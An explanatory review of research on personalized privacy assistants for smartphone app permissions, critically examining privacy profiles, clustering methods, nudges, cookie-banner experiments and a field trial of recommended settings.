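| Questions and prompts | Accuracy with purposes | Accuracy without purposes |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 78% (24 or 28 profiles) | no version stays within this limit |
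| About 40 | 83% (16 profiles) | 80% (18 profiles) |
| About 50 | 85% (14 profiles, needing only about 45) | 83% (12 profiles) |

Without an assistant, a person would have to answer 324 prompts to decide on every purpose. In this table, accuracy is higher with fewer profiles. Fewer profiles mean larger groups, whose members agree less often, so the assistant asks more questions and recommends only the answers most likely to be right.

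Changing the agreement rule has a similar effect. In the tests, lowering it from 80% to 70% reduced accuracy by about 5 percentage points and required three fewer questions or prompts. Raising it to 90% increased accuracy by about 5 points and required three more.

No participant answered questions about 36 apps. The estimates assume that the accuracy measured with six apps would stay the same.

The reduction in prompts may also be smaller than the comparison with 324 suggests. In an example with 20 profiles, the assistant had no recommendation in 24% of cases. That would mean 78 prompts out of 324 decisions, far more than the 30 to 40 in the table for similar numbers of profiles. A total of 108 decisions would give 26 prompts, which fits much better, so the simulation may have counted each permission once per app instead of once per purpose. Cutting 108 prompts to about 40 would still be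 useful, but much less impressive than cutting 324 to 40.

### When a prompt counts as a correct answer

The accuracy formula that Smullen and colleagues give is:

A = (C + null) / Q

Q is the number of decisions on which the assistant consults the profile, C is the number of correct recommendations, and "null" is the number of cases with no recommendation. Every prompt therefore raises the score.

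For example, suppose that accuracy is 83% and that 24 out of 100 decisions get no recommendation. The formula counts 83 decisions as correct, but 24 of these are prompts. That leaves 59 correct recommendations out of the 76 that the assistant made:

(83 − 24) / (100 − 24) = 59 / 76 ≈ 78%

The 24% comes from the example with 20 profiles. In the 36-app simulation, according to the paper, between 8% and 17% of cases needed a prompt. At those rates, the recommendations would be right about 80% to 82% of the time.

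Another passage in the paper describes accuracy as the number of correct recommendations divided by the number made. By that definition, the 83% would need no correction. The researchers more likely used the formula, because they also say that asking about everything gives 100% accuracy. An assistant that asked about everything would make no recommendations, so its accuracy under the other definition would be undefined.

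A result of 78% would be slightly disappointing, since the assistant recommends a setting only when at least 80% of a group agree. Two possible explanations are that the decision tree sometimes puts people in the wrong group and that each recommendation is based on few answers. With 20 profiles, the average group had about 45 people, each of whom had seen six apps drawn from 25 categories. That gives about 11 answers for each combination of category, permission and purpose. If only 65% of a group truly agreed, a sample of 11 people would still reach the 80% threshold about one time in five.

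The paper also doesn't report a base rate, so it is unclear how much better the profiles are than one set of defaults for everyone. Comparing the table's two columns is safer, since both come from the same people and method. At the same burden, the profiles with purposes were 2 or 3 points more accurate.

### Whether profiles are real types

A clustering program will divide any set of people into as many groups as the researcher requests, even if their preferences vary smoothly and have no natural boundaries. Researchers often check for boundaries with the silhouette score. For each person:

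s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the person's average distance from the others in their own group, and b is their average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the person clearly belongs in their group, 0 means they are on the border between two groups, and a negative score means they are closer to another group.

With 20 profiles, Smullen and colleagues got an average score of 0.03 when they left out purposes and −0.07 when they included them, so the average person was about as close to another group as to their own. Lin's four groups scored 0.55, which suggests much clearer boundaries. But Lin filled empty cells with similar people's ratings before calculating the score, which probably made the groups look more distinct than they were. The two studies also measured distance differently, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

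Later research gives little support to the idea of natural types. *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (Di Ruscio, Inverardi and colleagues, 2022) used a survey on fitness apps in which people had chosen one of Lin's four labels for themselves. A neural network trained to predict each person's label from their other answers always scored below 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

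They also found that 96.2% of people had very similar users who had chosen a different label. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a person has ten close matches, and each has a 75% chance of choosing the same label, there is a 94% chance that at least one will choose a different one. The neural network's failure is better evidence, but it may only mean that people are bad at classifying themselves. Lin had instead assigned people to groups using their ratings.

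Di Ruscio and colleagues proposed three groups instead: inattentive, attentive and solicitous. The network predicted these much better, with scores of 0.76 to 0.85. This is unsurprising, because the clustering had built the groups from people's answers. The researchers also concluded that general questions about privacy are enough to sort people, without questions about particular apps. In their own tests, however, questions about the app produced tighter groups.

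*Towards Usable Privacy Management for IoT TAPs* (Romare, Karegar and Fischer-Hübner, 2025) studied services such as IFTTT, which connect devices using rules like "if I leave home, lock the door". The researchers surveyed 301 people in Europe and the US, after telling them about risks such as a burglar learning when the house is empty. Two groups gave the highest silhouette score, a measure of how distinct groups are, at 0.31. The researchers chose three, which scored 0.21, partly because three would be more useful in a real system.

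The three groups, called Basic, Medium and High Privacy, contained 16%, 65% and 19% of the participants. The High group was more concerned than the Medium group on every question, and the Medium group was more concerned than the Basic group. The groups look more like three levels of concern on a single scale than three different kinds of people.

Romare and colleagues also asked participants to accept or refuse 36 combinations of data, purpose and recipient. Even the Basic group accepted no more than about 35% of the combinations for any kind of data, purpose or recipient. The researchers concluded that they couldn't give each group a different set of permissions, because all three mostly wanted to refuse. They suggested using the groups to decide how often the system should ask for confirmation. People in the High group would confirm every sensitive action, while those in the Basic group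 would consent once, when they installed the app.

The older categories have the same weakness. According to Inverardi and colleagues, Westin's 1990 index used four questions about privacy. People who gave three or four concerned answers counted as highly concerned, those who gave two as moderately concerned, and the rest as having low concern. One different answer could move someone into another category. *Notes July 2014 SOUPS* (Sidstamm, 2014) summarizes a talk in which Urban and Hoofnagle criticized Westin's middle group as a catch-all for everyone who didn't fit the other two. The same could be true of Lin's fence-sitters and the Medium Privacy group.

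The number of profiles also varies with what researchers want from them. The LBE study favored three profiles, and Lin favored four. The assistant that people later tried on their own phones used seven, and Smullen and colleagues got their best results with 14 to 28.

An assistant can still work even if people don't fall into natural types, just as small, medium and large clothes fit most people although bodies don't come in three sizes. The 80% rule is useful because it tests whether a group agrees on a particular setting, even if its members have little else in common. Profiles become misleading when the assistant treats them as facts about a person. Someone on the border between two groups could get very different recommendations after changing one answer, and telling people they are "unconcerned" might discourage them from reviewing their settings.

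### Asking for marital status to protect privacy

Marital status was one of the strongest predictors in the study by Smullen and colleagues. Divorced, widowed and never-married people were more likely to deny permissions, while married and separated people were more likely to allow them. The researchers called this surprising and had no explanation for it.

An assistant that uses this pattern may have to ask people for sensitive personal information before it can protect their data. Smullen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect that many people would provide the information if strongly guaranteed that the assistant would use it only for their settings, but they did not ask people whether they would. If people refused, the assistant could ask more questions about apps or work with somewhat less accurate predictions.

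The paper doesn't report how well the profiles work without marital status, so it isn't clear how much accuracy would be lost by leaving it out. The paper reports that marital status was statistically significant, but with thousands of answers even a small effect can be significant. Lin found that gender, age and education were useless for assigning people to profiles, and Romare and colleagues found no significant link between their groups and gender, age or region, but neither study tested marital status.

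Using marital status to assign profiles could also be unfair. Two people who give the same answers about apps could get different recommendations because one is married and the other is divorced. The married person would tend to get weaker protection because of what other married people chose. Asking whether a game should see their contacts would be less intrusive than asking about marital status, and more relevant to the decision.

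## Informing people before learning from their choices

An assistant that learns from people's settings also learns oversights like Marta's. Some come from data collection that people never see, and others from defaults they leave unchanged. *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2015) reports that after Facebook changed the default visibility of several profile fields, the share of Carnegie Mellon members whose profiles publicly showed their high school roughly doubled between 2009 and 2010. An assistant trained on the 2010 profiles would have inferred that students had become more open about their schooling.

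Habit and wording also affect how people respond to cookie banners, which ask permission to use cookies, the small files many websites use to track visitors. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) reports a French experiment with 3,947 people. When asked why they had accepted cookies, half said they had done so out of habit. When the buttons read "Accept all" and "Decline all", 17% refused or customized their choice, compared with 47% when they read "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked".

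Some recorded choices are the opposite of what the person meant. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a US study, found that 52.2% of participants thought closing a cookie banner meant rejecting cookies. Most US websites treat closing the banner as accepting cookies.

### A permission manager, then daily nudges

In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) tested whether people would change their app permissions once they knew more. The 23 participants, whose median age was 23, used their own Android phones in the summer of 2014. They had an average of 89 apps, including preinstalled ones.

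The researchers gave participants AppOps, a permission manager that Google had hidden in Android 4.3 and soon removed. It listed the apps that had accessed each kind of data and let users turn off an app's permissions one by one. Only one participant was sure they had used it before.

For the first week, the researchers only recorded what the apps did. They then told participants about AppOps by email and text message and left them to use it for a week. During the last eight days, participants also received up to one nudge a day about their location, contacts, calendar or call logs. The nudge filled the screen and showed how many apps had accessed the data and how often, naming three of them. Participants could open AppOps, see a fuller report, or tap "Keep sharing".

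| | AppOps only (7 days) | AppOps and nudges (8 days) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reviewed their permissions | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Total number of reviews | 51 | 69 |
| People who restricted an app | 15 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Permissions restricted | 272 | 122 |
| Apps affected | 76 | 47 |
| Permissions allowed again | 1 | 6 |

Participants restricted fewer permissions in the final phase, partly because they had already dealt with 272. Their interest was also fading. On day 10 of the study, 39% of them used AppOps, but by day 14, just before the nudges began, only 4% did. With the nudges, 11 people who had already restricted some permissions restricted more, and five who had restricted none began to do so. (These 16 people are 70% of the sample, although the paper's abstract gives 58%.)

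Everyone went through the same phases in the same order, so the study had no control group. Still, participants made 95 of the 122 restrictions within ten minutes of responding to a nudge, which suggests that the nudges caused most of the later changes. One man blocked and then deleted the Weather Channel app after learning that it had accessed his location thousands of times in a few days.

Participants allowed again only seven of the 394 permissions they had restricted, or fewer than 2%, but this rate covers at most 15 days. It also provides little information about restrictions that caused no trouble, since people had no reason to go back to them.

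### Training on the revised settings

The study suggests a way to collect better training data. Researchers can first show people what their apps have been doing, give them several days to change their settings, and then record those settings for an assistant to learn from. Liu and colleagues did this with their 84 users. They also ignored an app's settings if the person had neither opened the app during the study nor set its permissions by hand.

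Das, Degeling and Sadeh (2017) argue in the lecture slides *Session III* that people who have received nudges choose settings that are more likely to reflect their "true" preferences and less likely to lead to regret.

The method probably works better for denials than for permissions that people leave on. Someone who turns off a permission has at least acted deliberately. Someone who leaves it on after a week of nudges may approve of it or may have been busy. Participants in the study by Almuhimedi and colleagues ignored 33% of the 125 nudges they received and tapped "Keep sharing" for another 25%. In interviews, some said they had tapped it just to clear the screen. One woman said she would definitely have changed the setting if she hadn't been at work.

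An assistant trained on such data would therefore still learn some "allow" settings that nobody had endorsed. Researchers could estimate how many by asking people to confirm a sample of the permissions they had left on.

### How a nudge steers

Nudges also steer people toward a particular choice. Almuhimedi and colleagues wanted participants to open AppOps, so they highlighted the button that opened it. They worded the alternative, "Keep sharing my location", to draw attention to its downside.

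The number in the message also had a strong effect. All eight people interviewed said it caught their attention, and participants were more likely to open AppOps when the number was higher. But few people know how often a legitimate weather app checks a phone's location. The logs recorded how often apps accessed data, not whether they sent it anywhere, so "shared" may be too strong a word. An app that reads Marta's location once and sells it does her more harm than one that reads it 5,000 times to update the forecast on her screen, but a nudge based on counts would make her more wary of the second app.

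AppOps may have steered people as well. Only 30 of the 95 restrictions that followed a nudge concerned the kind of data the nudge had mentioned. When participants selected an app, AppOps showed all the app's permissions together, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have led people to restrict more than they had intended. Alternatively, learning about one kind of access may have made people distrust the whole app.

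It is less clear how much the rest of the message matters. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people followed 23.9% of the nudges that mentioned targeted advertising and 17.8% of the others. The draft describes this difference as highly significant. But 84 people who each got one nudge a day for a week received fewer than 600 in total, so a gap of 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

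The effect of information can also fade quickly. Almuhimedi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 15-second delay between a privacy notice and a choice could cancel the notice's effect. A nudge with a settings button records the choices people make while the message is fresh, which may differ from those they would make the next day.

Nudges worked less well when repeated. Participants opened AppOps after 23 of 41 first nudges about a kind of data, but after only 11 of the 41 second nudges, which came four days later. The researchers attribute the drop to people's preferences not having changed in the meantime. Participants may also have been tired of the messages.

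### The settings people start from

The way people first set up an app can also influence them. Wilson and colleagues studied this with 33 people, nearly all students, who spent three weeks using Locaccino, an app that shared their location with chosen Facebook friends.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two ways of setting up the app. One group answered two questions, based on privacy profiles from earlier research, about which friends could always see their location and which could see it only when they were at work. The other group wrote their own rules, choosing the people, times and places. Both groups then had the same controls, and the researchers encouraged them to change any settings they disliked.

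Every evening, participants reviewed about 20 imaginary requests for their location. The requests used the names of real friends and places where the participant had been that day. The profile group's settings would have granted 51% of the requests, compared with 36% for the other group. The groups were about equally satisfied with the results (81% and 82%).

The groups also edited their settings differently. People who had started with profiles mostly added friends to existing rules, nearly always rules that shared their location at all times. Those who had written their own rules mostly added new ones for a few friends, with varying limits on time and place. In the last week, only five people changed anything.

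The difference in sharing is suggestive, but the evidence isn't strong. The p-value was 0.04 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and would be about 0.08 on the usual two-tailed test. The study also compared two ways of setting up the app, not two starting profiles, so it can't show whether a stricter profile would have led people to share less.

Participants could also say that they were unhappy with a refusal, which helps to separate what they wanted from what they had failed to change. If those refused requests count as ones they wanted to grant, the profile group was willing to grant 67% of requests and the other group 55%. Both groups therefore had stricter settings than they wanted and left many of them unchanged. The remaining 12-point gap might mean that the set-up had changed people's preferences, but it was not statistically significant.

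Acquisti and colleagues describe an experiment with a much larger effect. Researchers gave shoppers at a mall either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that linked purchases to their name, then offered to swap it for the other kind. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, but only 9.7% of those who started with the $12 card switched to the anonymous one.

Both groups faced the same choice between anonymity and two dollars. If shoppers had known what anonymity was worth to them and acted on it, about the same share of each group would have ended up with the anonymous card. Some may not have bothered to swap, but this would also be a problem for an assistant that treated their final choice as a preference.

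The review by Acquisti and colleagues contains many similar findings. People admitted to more bad behavior on a casual-looking website than on a formal one, although other people judged the formal site much safer. Assurances of confidentiality often made people reveal less by reminding them of privacy. Acquisti and colleagues conclude that the same person can be very concerned about privacy in one situation and indifferent in another. If so, a single label such as "unconcerned" is misleading, though a profile with separate answers for different apps and purposes can capture some of this variation.

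### Revealing a preference or forming one

One view is that people have fairly settled preferences and that information helps them act on these. An experiment in the same review supports this view. Researchers asked people to buy products through a search engine, and most chose the cheapest seller. When the search engine also clearly showed how well each seller protected privacy, most paid about 5% more to buy from a more protective one. The man who deleted his weather app also seems to have had a prior expectation that the app violated.

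On the other view, people often have no settled answer until someone asks, and how the question is asked helps to form one. Acquisti and colleagues argue that people are often unsure of their privacy preferences and look for cues. A nudge is one such cue, so a person might deny access after reading how often an app checks their location, but allow it after reading what the app does with the data. Both answers would be sincere, and neither would be the person's "true" preference.

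The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Das and colleagues write of "true" preferences in their slides, but they also call preferences "complex and malleable". Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein (2021), in *The Drive for Privacy and the Difficulty of Achieving It*, write that interfaces can influence behavior but probably can't change human nature. A person could have a lasting desire for privacy and still have no fixed opinion about whether a particular game should see their contacts.

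A simple model shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a person allows access when

v + s > 0

Here v is how much they value allowing access, and s is the push from the screen, which can be positive or negative. Both sides accept that s exists. The question is whether v stays the same once the person has the facts and the screen is gone, or whether the push has become part of v. Three kinds of experiment could help to answer it:

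| Experiment | Expected result if preferences are settled | Expected result if asking helps to form them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again weeks later, in neutral words | The effect of the original wording disappears | Some of the effect remains |
| Nudge one group towards sharing and another away from it, then give both the same facts | The groups end up with similar choices | The groups stay apart |
| Assign starting profiles at random | People edit their way to similar settings | Settings stay closer to the starting profile |

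In each case, researchers would have to ask people to choose again. Checking whether a setting was still in place wouldn't be enough, because people may leave a setting alone even after their preference has changed.

### Evidence from cookie banners

Since 2020, researchers have tried parts of these experiments with cookie banners. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) tested nudges towards accepting and refusing cookies. In their first experiment, with 228 people, nudges towards accepting made little difference because most people accepted everything anyway. In the second, with 255 people, more people refused when the banner preselected refusal or put acceptance behind an extra step.

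Bielova and colleagues reported a cookie acceptance rate of 94% with the first set of nudges and 53% with the second. An assistant that learned only from choices made with the first set would infer that nearly everyone wanted cookies.

Bielova and colleagues also tested whether the effects lasted. Their participants visited three fictitious online shops. Each person saw one of six banners at the first shop, the same banner at the second, and a neutral banner at the third. The table leaves out a banner that highlighted "Accept", which had no significant effect.

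| Banner on the first two websites | Refused or customized on the first website | Refused or customized on the third website |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 19% |
| Refusing takes an extra step | 4% | 10% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% |
| Buttons mention tracking | 47% | 36% |
| Traffic-light colors and warning symbols | 38% | 27% |

Roughly 40% to 70% of each banner's effect, measured against the neutral group, remained on the third website. But the whole experiment took about seven minutes, so we don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

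Highlighting "Decline" gave people no information about tracking, yet its effect lasted at least as well as the effect of buttons that mentioned tracking. People can therefore keep making the same choice without being better informed. Those who declined once may have kept declining because they found that the website still worked. In earlier research that Bielova and colleagues review, 48% of people thought that declining cookies would block or break a website.

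The researchers later reminded participants of their first choice and asked if they were satisfied with it. With the neutral banner, 54% were satisfied, compared with 44% when refusing took an extra step and 64% with either the tracking buttons or the traffic-light colors. This difference is some evidence that many people already preferred privacy. If people simply came to like whatever a banner had steered them towards, the direction of the nudge wouldn't matter.

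Highlighting "Decline" doubled the share of people who refused or customized, but raised satisfaction only to 58%. With about 650 people per banner, that increase could be due to chance. The warnings in the other two banners may have made people feel better about refusing, not just more likely to do it.

Farronato and colleagues observed the real browsing of participants in the US, who installed a browser extension that showed randomly chosen cookie banners for a week and carried out their choices where it could. With a neutral banner, 61% accepted all cookies. Hiding the "reject" option behind an extra click reduced rejections by 9.4 percentage points, while changing the color or order had an effect of less than 4 points.

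When the banner design stayed the same, only 30.8% of people made different choices on different websites. The share rose to 68.9% when the designs varied, although part of this increase may have come from counting more choices per person. The study models each choice as the result of an underlying preference and the effect of the banner. This is useful for estimating both, but it can't test whether the banner helped form the preference, because the preference is assumed to exist.

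None of these three studies asked people about the same decision again after days or weeks, and none concerned app permissions. People spent about four seconds on a neutral banner in the French experiment. They may have firmer opinions about who can see their contacts or read their messages.

This uncertainty matters for an assistant because one-sided nudges can create agreement in its training data. Suppose 70% of a group would deny flashlight apps access to their location after reading a neutral description, but 85% would do so after seeing an alarming number. Under the 80% rule that Smullen and colleagues used, an assistant trained on the neutral answers would ask Marta what she wanted, while one trained on the nudged answers would recommend "deny". If she accepted, the recommendation would seem to have been right.

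Researchers could reduce this risk by randomly giving participants different but equally truthful messages before recording their settings. If a group makes the same choice whichever message its members saw, that choice is a better basis for a recommendation. If the choice depends on the message, the assistant should prompt the user to choose.

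## A field trial of recommended settings on people's own phones

To learn whether people want the settings an assistant predicts for them, researchers have to show them the predictions and see what they do. Liu and colleagues did this in *Follow My Recommendations* with 72 people on their own Android phones. The assistant recommended settings to 49 of them, and the other 23 managed their permissions without it as a control group.

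The January 2016 draft, *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, explains the method in detail and reports results for individual users, but it covers only 51 people, 29 with the assistant and 22 without. The two versions probably describe the same trial at different stages. If so, nearly everyone added after the draft used the assistant, which makes the final groups a little harder to compare.

### Settings from 84 nudged users

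In the draft, Liu and colleagues describe a two-week study that first collected examples for the assistant to learn from. They recruited owners of rooted phones through Reddit, Facebook groups and technology forums. Of the 114 people who installed the study's app, 84 finished. They cared more about privacy than most people do. About 65% said they disabled cookies, compared with 44% of the general population.

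The trial used a simplified version of the permission manager AppOps, with switches for each app's access to location, contacts, messages, call logs, the camera and the calendar. Next to each switch, it showed how often the app had used that permission in the past seven days and, where the researchers had the information, the likely purpose. Participants used the permission manager as they liked for a week and then received one nudge a day for another week.

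By the end, participants had denied 41% of the requests for call logs but only 5% of those for the camera. They denied 25% of the permissions that apps used for targeted advertising, compared with 13% of those that apps needed to function.

Some of these choices had little to do with privacy. Of ten participants interviewed, four said they had denied permissions to save battery power, and four said they had denied them to apps they didn't use. An assistant that learns from these settings will treat an attempt to save power as a wish to keep one's location private. Some "allow" settings were also reluctant. One participant disliked Snapchat's use of contacts for tracking but allowed it because the app also needed the contacts for a useful feature, and Android had one switch for both.

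### From a table of preferences to seven profiles

Liu and colleagues put each person's settings into a table of app category by permission by purpose, with scores from −1 (always deny) to 1 (always allow). Most of the cells were empty at first. With 25 app categories, six permissions and four purposes, for example, the table would have 600 cells, while the average participant supplied 42 settings. The researchers filled the gaps with tensor factorization, a method that looks for a few simple patterns that can reproduce the known cells:

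cell ≈ (a₁ × b₁ × c₁) + (a₂ × b₂ × c₂) + …

In each term, a depends only on the app category, b only on the permission and c only on the purpose. The program finds the values that minimize the total squared error on the known cells, then uses the same formula to estimate the empty ones. Someone who has refused data access for advertising in several kinds of app will therefore tend to get a negative estimate for advertising in the others.

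These estimates rested on weak evidence about purpose. Liu and colleagues could show a purpose for 42.5% of the apps that requested the camera and 35.1% of those that requested contacts, but only 8.6% of those that requested location. The third dimension of the table therefore held no real information for most location settings.

The next step was hierarchical clustering, which Lin had also used. The researchers measured how far apart two people were by cosine distance:

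distance = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x and y are the two people's tables, each written as one long list of numbers. The distance is 0 if the lists have the same pattern, even if one person's answers are more extreme, and 2 if they are exact opposites. The researchers tried several distance measures and numbers of groups and kept the combination that gave the best predictions, which had seven groups.

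Of the 84 people, 67 (80%) fell into one permissive profile, and two fell into a profile that denied almost everything. The other 15 were spread over five profiles that allowed or denied access depending on the kind of app and the purpose. *Assistance, Please! Smartphone Users Prefer Help with Privacy Settings* (Schaffhauser, 2016) describes one profile that denied social and finance apps access to location and contacts, and another that more often denied access to call logs. Liu and colleagues matched the seven profiles to Lin's four, in which the 67 people correspond to the "unconcerned" and the two to the "conservatives".

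The five profiles are based on 15 people, an average of three per profile. The assistant's recommendations to a new user may therefore reflect the habits of only three people, who may all be young men from an Android forum.

Finally, Liu and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary separating "allow" cases from "deny" cases by the widest margin. In the draft, its F1 score was 90.02% with profiles, compared with 74.24% without them.

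The improvement is large, but the 90% is probably too optimistic, regardless of whether "allow" or "deny" was the target. The researchers chose the number of profiles and other options to maximize this score. Tiny profiles can also inflate it. In a profile of two people, the label nearly identifies the person, so a classifier trained on some of that person's settings can easily predict the rest. A new user's profile is based on a few yes-or-no answers, which provide much less information.

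Liu and colleagues checked whether 84 people were enough. Using Lin's ratings from 725 people, they drew random samples of 20 to 400 people and built profiles from each, repeating this 50 times for each sample size. With 80 people and at least five profiles, the F1 score was above 70%, and larger samples improved it only slightly. This supports the method for the typical user but is less reassuring about the rarer profiles, because an average score hardly changes if the assistant serves a small minority badly.

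### Nine days with the assistant

Suppose Marta has a rooted phone and joins the trial. For two days, the assistant only records how often her apps use each permission. On the third day, it opens and asks her up to five questions.

Before the first question, the best guess is that she belongs to the permissive profile, since 80% of the training group did, but her answers can change that. *Personalized Privacy Assistant*, a patent application by Sadeh, Liu and colleagues (2019), includes example screens with questions about whether the user is comfortable with social apps accessing their location or using the camera, and with finance apps accessing their location. Below each question, the assistant used in the trial listed the apps on the user's phone that the answer would affect and how often each had used the permission.

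Marta tells the assistant that she doesn't want social or finance apps to see her location. The assistant assigns her to a profile, checks her installed apps and lists the permissions it predicts she would want to deny. It suggests that she stop PayPal and Snapchat from seeing her location. She taps a question mark next to Snapchat and reads that people with her profile are mostly uncomfortable with social apps using their location for tracking and profiling.

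She agrees about PayPal but switches Snapchat back to "allow" because she likes seeing her friends on its map. Denying access would have blocked the map along with the tracking. The assistant used purposes in its predictions and explanations, but it couldn't allow or deny each purpose separately on the phone. She confirms the list, rates her comfort with the recommendations from 1 to 7 and gives a reason for her choices.

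Her flashlight app isn't on the list. The assistant recommends settings by app category, so it would have flagged the flashlight only if people with her profile usually denied location to apps in that category. After she confirms the list, the permission manager opens, and she sees how often the flashlight has read her location and turns off its access herself.

Each day for the next six days, she gets a nudge about one kind of data. When she changes a setting, or closes the permission manager without changing anything, she sometimes gets a short question about why.

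The control group had the same permission manager from the third day and the same nudges. The trial therefore tested whether a few questions and a list of recommendations add anything for people who already have a good permission manager and a daily reminder to use it.

### What people accepted and kept

In the published trial, Liu and colleagues found that users adopted 78.7% of the recommendations and later changed 5.1% of the settings they had adopted, so about 75% of the recommendations were still in place when the trial ended.

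According to Inverardi and colleagues' summary of the published comparison, people with the assistant settled on their settings faster than the control group. They also felt comfortable with the recommendations and thought their privacy had improved.

News reports made stronger claims. Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), presents privacy settings as a task that an app may do better than its user. According to Schaffhauser, most people preferred the assistant's settings to those they could work out for themselves. But nobody in the trial chose a full set of settings alone and then compared it with the assistant's. Users saw one list, which they could accept or change. Schaffhauser also gives the size of the trial as 84, which was the number of people in the earlier study.

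The draft has a lower acceptance rate of 73.7% (123 of 167 recommendations). People in the training data had denied only 19% of their settings, so the assistant had clearly found permissions that these users were much more willing to deny than the average permission.

The percentage is a share of all recommendations, and some people received far more of them than others. Of the 29 people with the assistant in the draft, 16 received at least one recommendation. Seven accepted all of theirs, seven accepted some and two accepted none. In a chart of the results by user, the four people who accepted the most account for 67 of the 123 acceptances, while another four accepted one each. If a few people had had different preferences, the overall rate could have changed by several percentage points.

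These 16 people rated their comfort with the recommendations at 6.2 out of 7 on average. The 15 who completed the exit survey rated the recommendations' usefulness lower, at an average of 5 out of 7, or "somewhat useful", and three of them found the recommendations somewhat useless. Ten said the recommendations had helped them configure their phone, and two said they had helped them decide. One participant said a single click had replaced 10 to 20 clicks through menus.

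People who turned down a recommendation usually did so because they wanted an app to keep working. Of the seven who accepted only some of their recommendations, five said the others would have restricted an app's features, and four said they would have broken the app. Three said the recommendations didn't match their preferences.

To prevent most of these refusals, the assistant would need data on which permissions each app can do without. A better model of people's privacy preferences wouldn't help much. Sadeh and colleagues propose a database that would record whether an app crashes or loses features when it lacks a permission. The assistant could then avoid recommending denials that would cause these problems.

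### The denials the assistant missed

The assistant recommended only denials, so the acceptance rate estimates its precision but not its recall, which is the share of wanted denials that it found.

The draft's figures give a rough estimate of recall, the share of users' denials that the assistant had recommended. On the day they received their recommendations, users accepted 123 denials and added 85 of their own, so recall was about 59% (123 of 208). The same people denied another 36 permissions during the six days of nudges, which lowers the estimate to about 50% (123 of 244).

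The true figure could be even lower, because people surely overlooked some permissions they would have wanted to deny. It could also be higher, because a few of the extra denials may have been experiments or attempts to save battery. Either way, users still had a lot to do after the assistant finished. Liu and colleagues concluded that the assistant could recommend denials more aggressively.

The first-day figures also give an F1 score for the assistant in actual use:

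F1 = (2 × 123) / (167 + 208) ≈ 66%

Here 167 is the number of denials the assistant proposed, and 208 is the number users made. If the laboratory score of 90.02% was also for denials, the assistant did much worse with new people than with the people it had learned from. That would be unsurprising, since it had only a handful of answers from each new user. If the 90.02% was for "allow", the two scores can't be compared.

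Another problem was that 13 of the 29 people in the draft received no recommendations, because they had either answered "yes" to most of the questions or had none of the apps their profile would restrict. The assistant advised them to keep their current settings. Android allowed everything by default, and the trial had excluded anyone who had used a privacy manager before, so this amounted to advising them to leave every permission on.

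Telling people that their settings were fine was also a recommendation, and it covered all of their settings, but the acceptance rate doesn't include it. If Marta had answered "yes" to most of the questions, the assistant would have told her that her settings were fine, including the one for the flashlight. The 13 people who got this message changed significantly fewer settings than the 16 who received recommended changes. They may have had fewer objections to what their apps were doing, or the message may have reassured them.

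The new users' profiles are also a little puzzling. If 80% of them had belonged to the permissive profile, as in the training group, about 23 of the 29 should have received few or no recommendations. Perhaps even the permissive profile led to some denials, or perhaps the questions, which showed how often each app had used a permission, made people answer more strictly than they would have set their phones.

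Comparing everyone who had the assistant with the control group avoids some of these difficulties. The figures come from the draft, except for the last row, which is calculated from the others:

| | With the assistant (29 people) | Control group (22 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions denied on the first day | 208 (123 of them recommended) | 101 |
| Permissions denied during six days of nudges | 36 | 39 |
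| Permissions allowed again | 18 | 8 |
| Denials still in place at the end, per person | 7.8 | 6.0 |

People with the assistant made 85% of their denials on the first day, compared with 72% for the control group. This fits the published finding that they arrived at their settings faster. By the end of the trial, the control group had caught up somewhat, and the difference in the number of changes per person was not statistically significant.

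Liu and colleagues found a significant difference between the control group and the 16 people who received recommendations. As they acknowledge, this comparison is unfair because the assistant made recommendations mainly to people whose answers showed they wanted more privacy, while the control group included people with all kinds of privacy preferences.

The groups also did not differ significantly in how comfortable they were with their settings at the end. The draft's introduction lists greater comfort among its findings, but its results section doesn't support this. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. According to the draft's figures, the assistant saved people time, but it is uncertain whether they ended up with better settings.

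### Trust, inertia and agreement

Users might have kept the recommended settings because they agreed with them, trusted the assistant to know best, or never got around to changing them, so keeping the settings doesn't show that users endorsed them.

Part of the result must be due to users agreeing with the recommendations. They turned down about a quarter of them, mostly for sensible reasons, so they weren't tapping "OK" without looking. They also kept adjusting other permissions during the following week, so they are unlikely to have left many recommended denials in place that they disliked.

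Trust also influenced whether people accepted the recommendations. Of the seven people who accepted every recommendation, five said the recommendations matched their preferences and five said they trusted the assistant, so at least three gave both reasons. The two reasons are hard to separate, even in principle, because a person who has never thought about whether PayPal should know their location may adopt the assistant's recommendation and then sincerely describe it as their own preference.

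The evidence for inertia is that people rarely reverse any denial. In the draft, users changed 5.6% of the recommended settings they had accepted (about 7 of 123). The control group, which had chosen its denials without recommendations, reversed 5.7% of them (8 of 140). In the earlier study by Almuhimedi and colleagues, participants reversed fewer than 2% of their restrictions. A low reversal rate therefore seems normal for denied permissions, whether or not the denial was recommended.

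The assistant's recommendations lasted as well as people's own decisions, which can be read in its favor. But if people seldom revisit any setting, bad recommendations will last as well as good ones. The numbers are also so small that the trial could have missed a reversal rate for recommended settings twice as high as the control group's.

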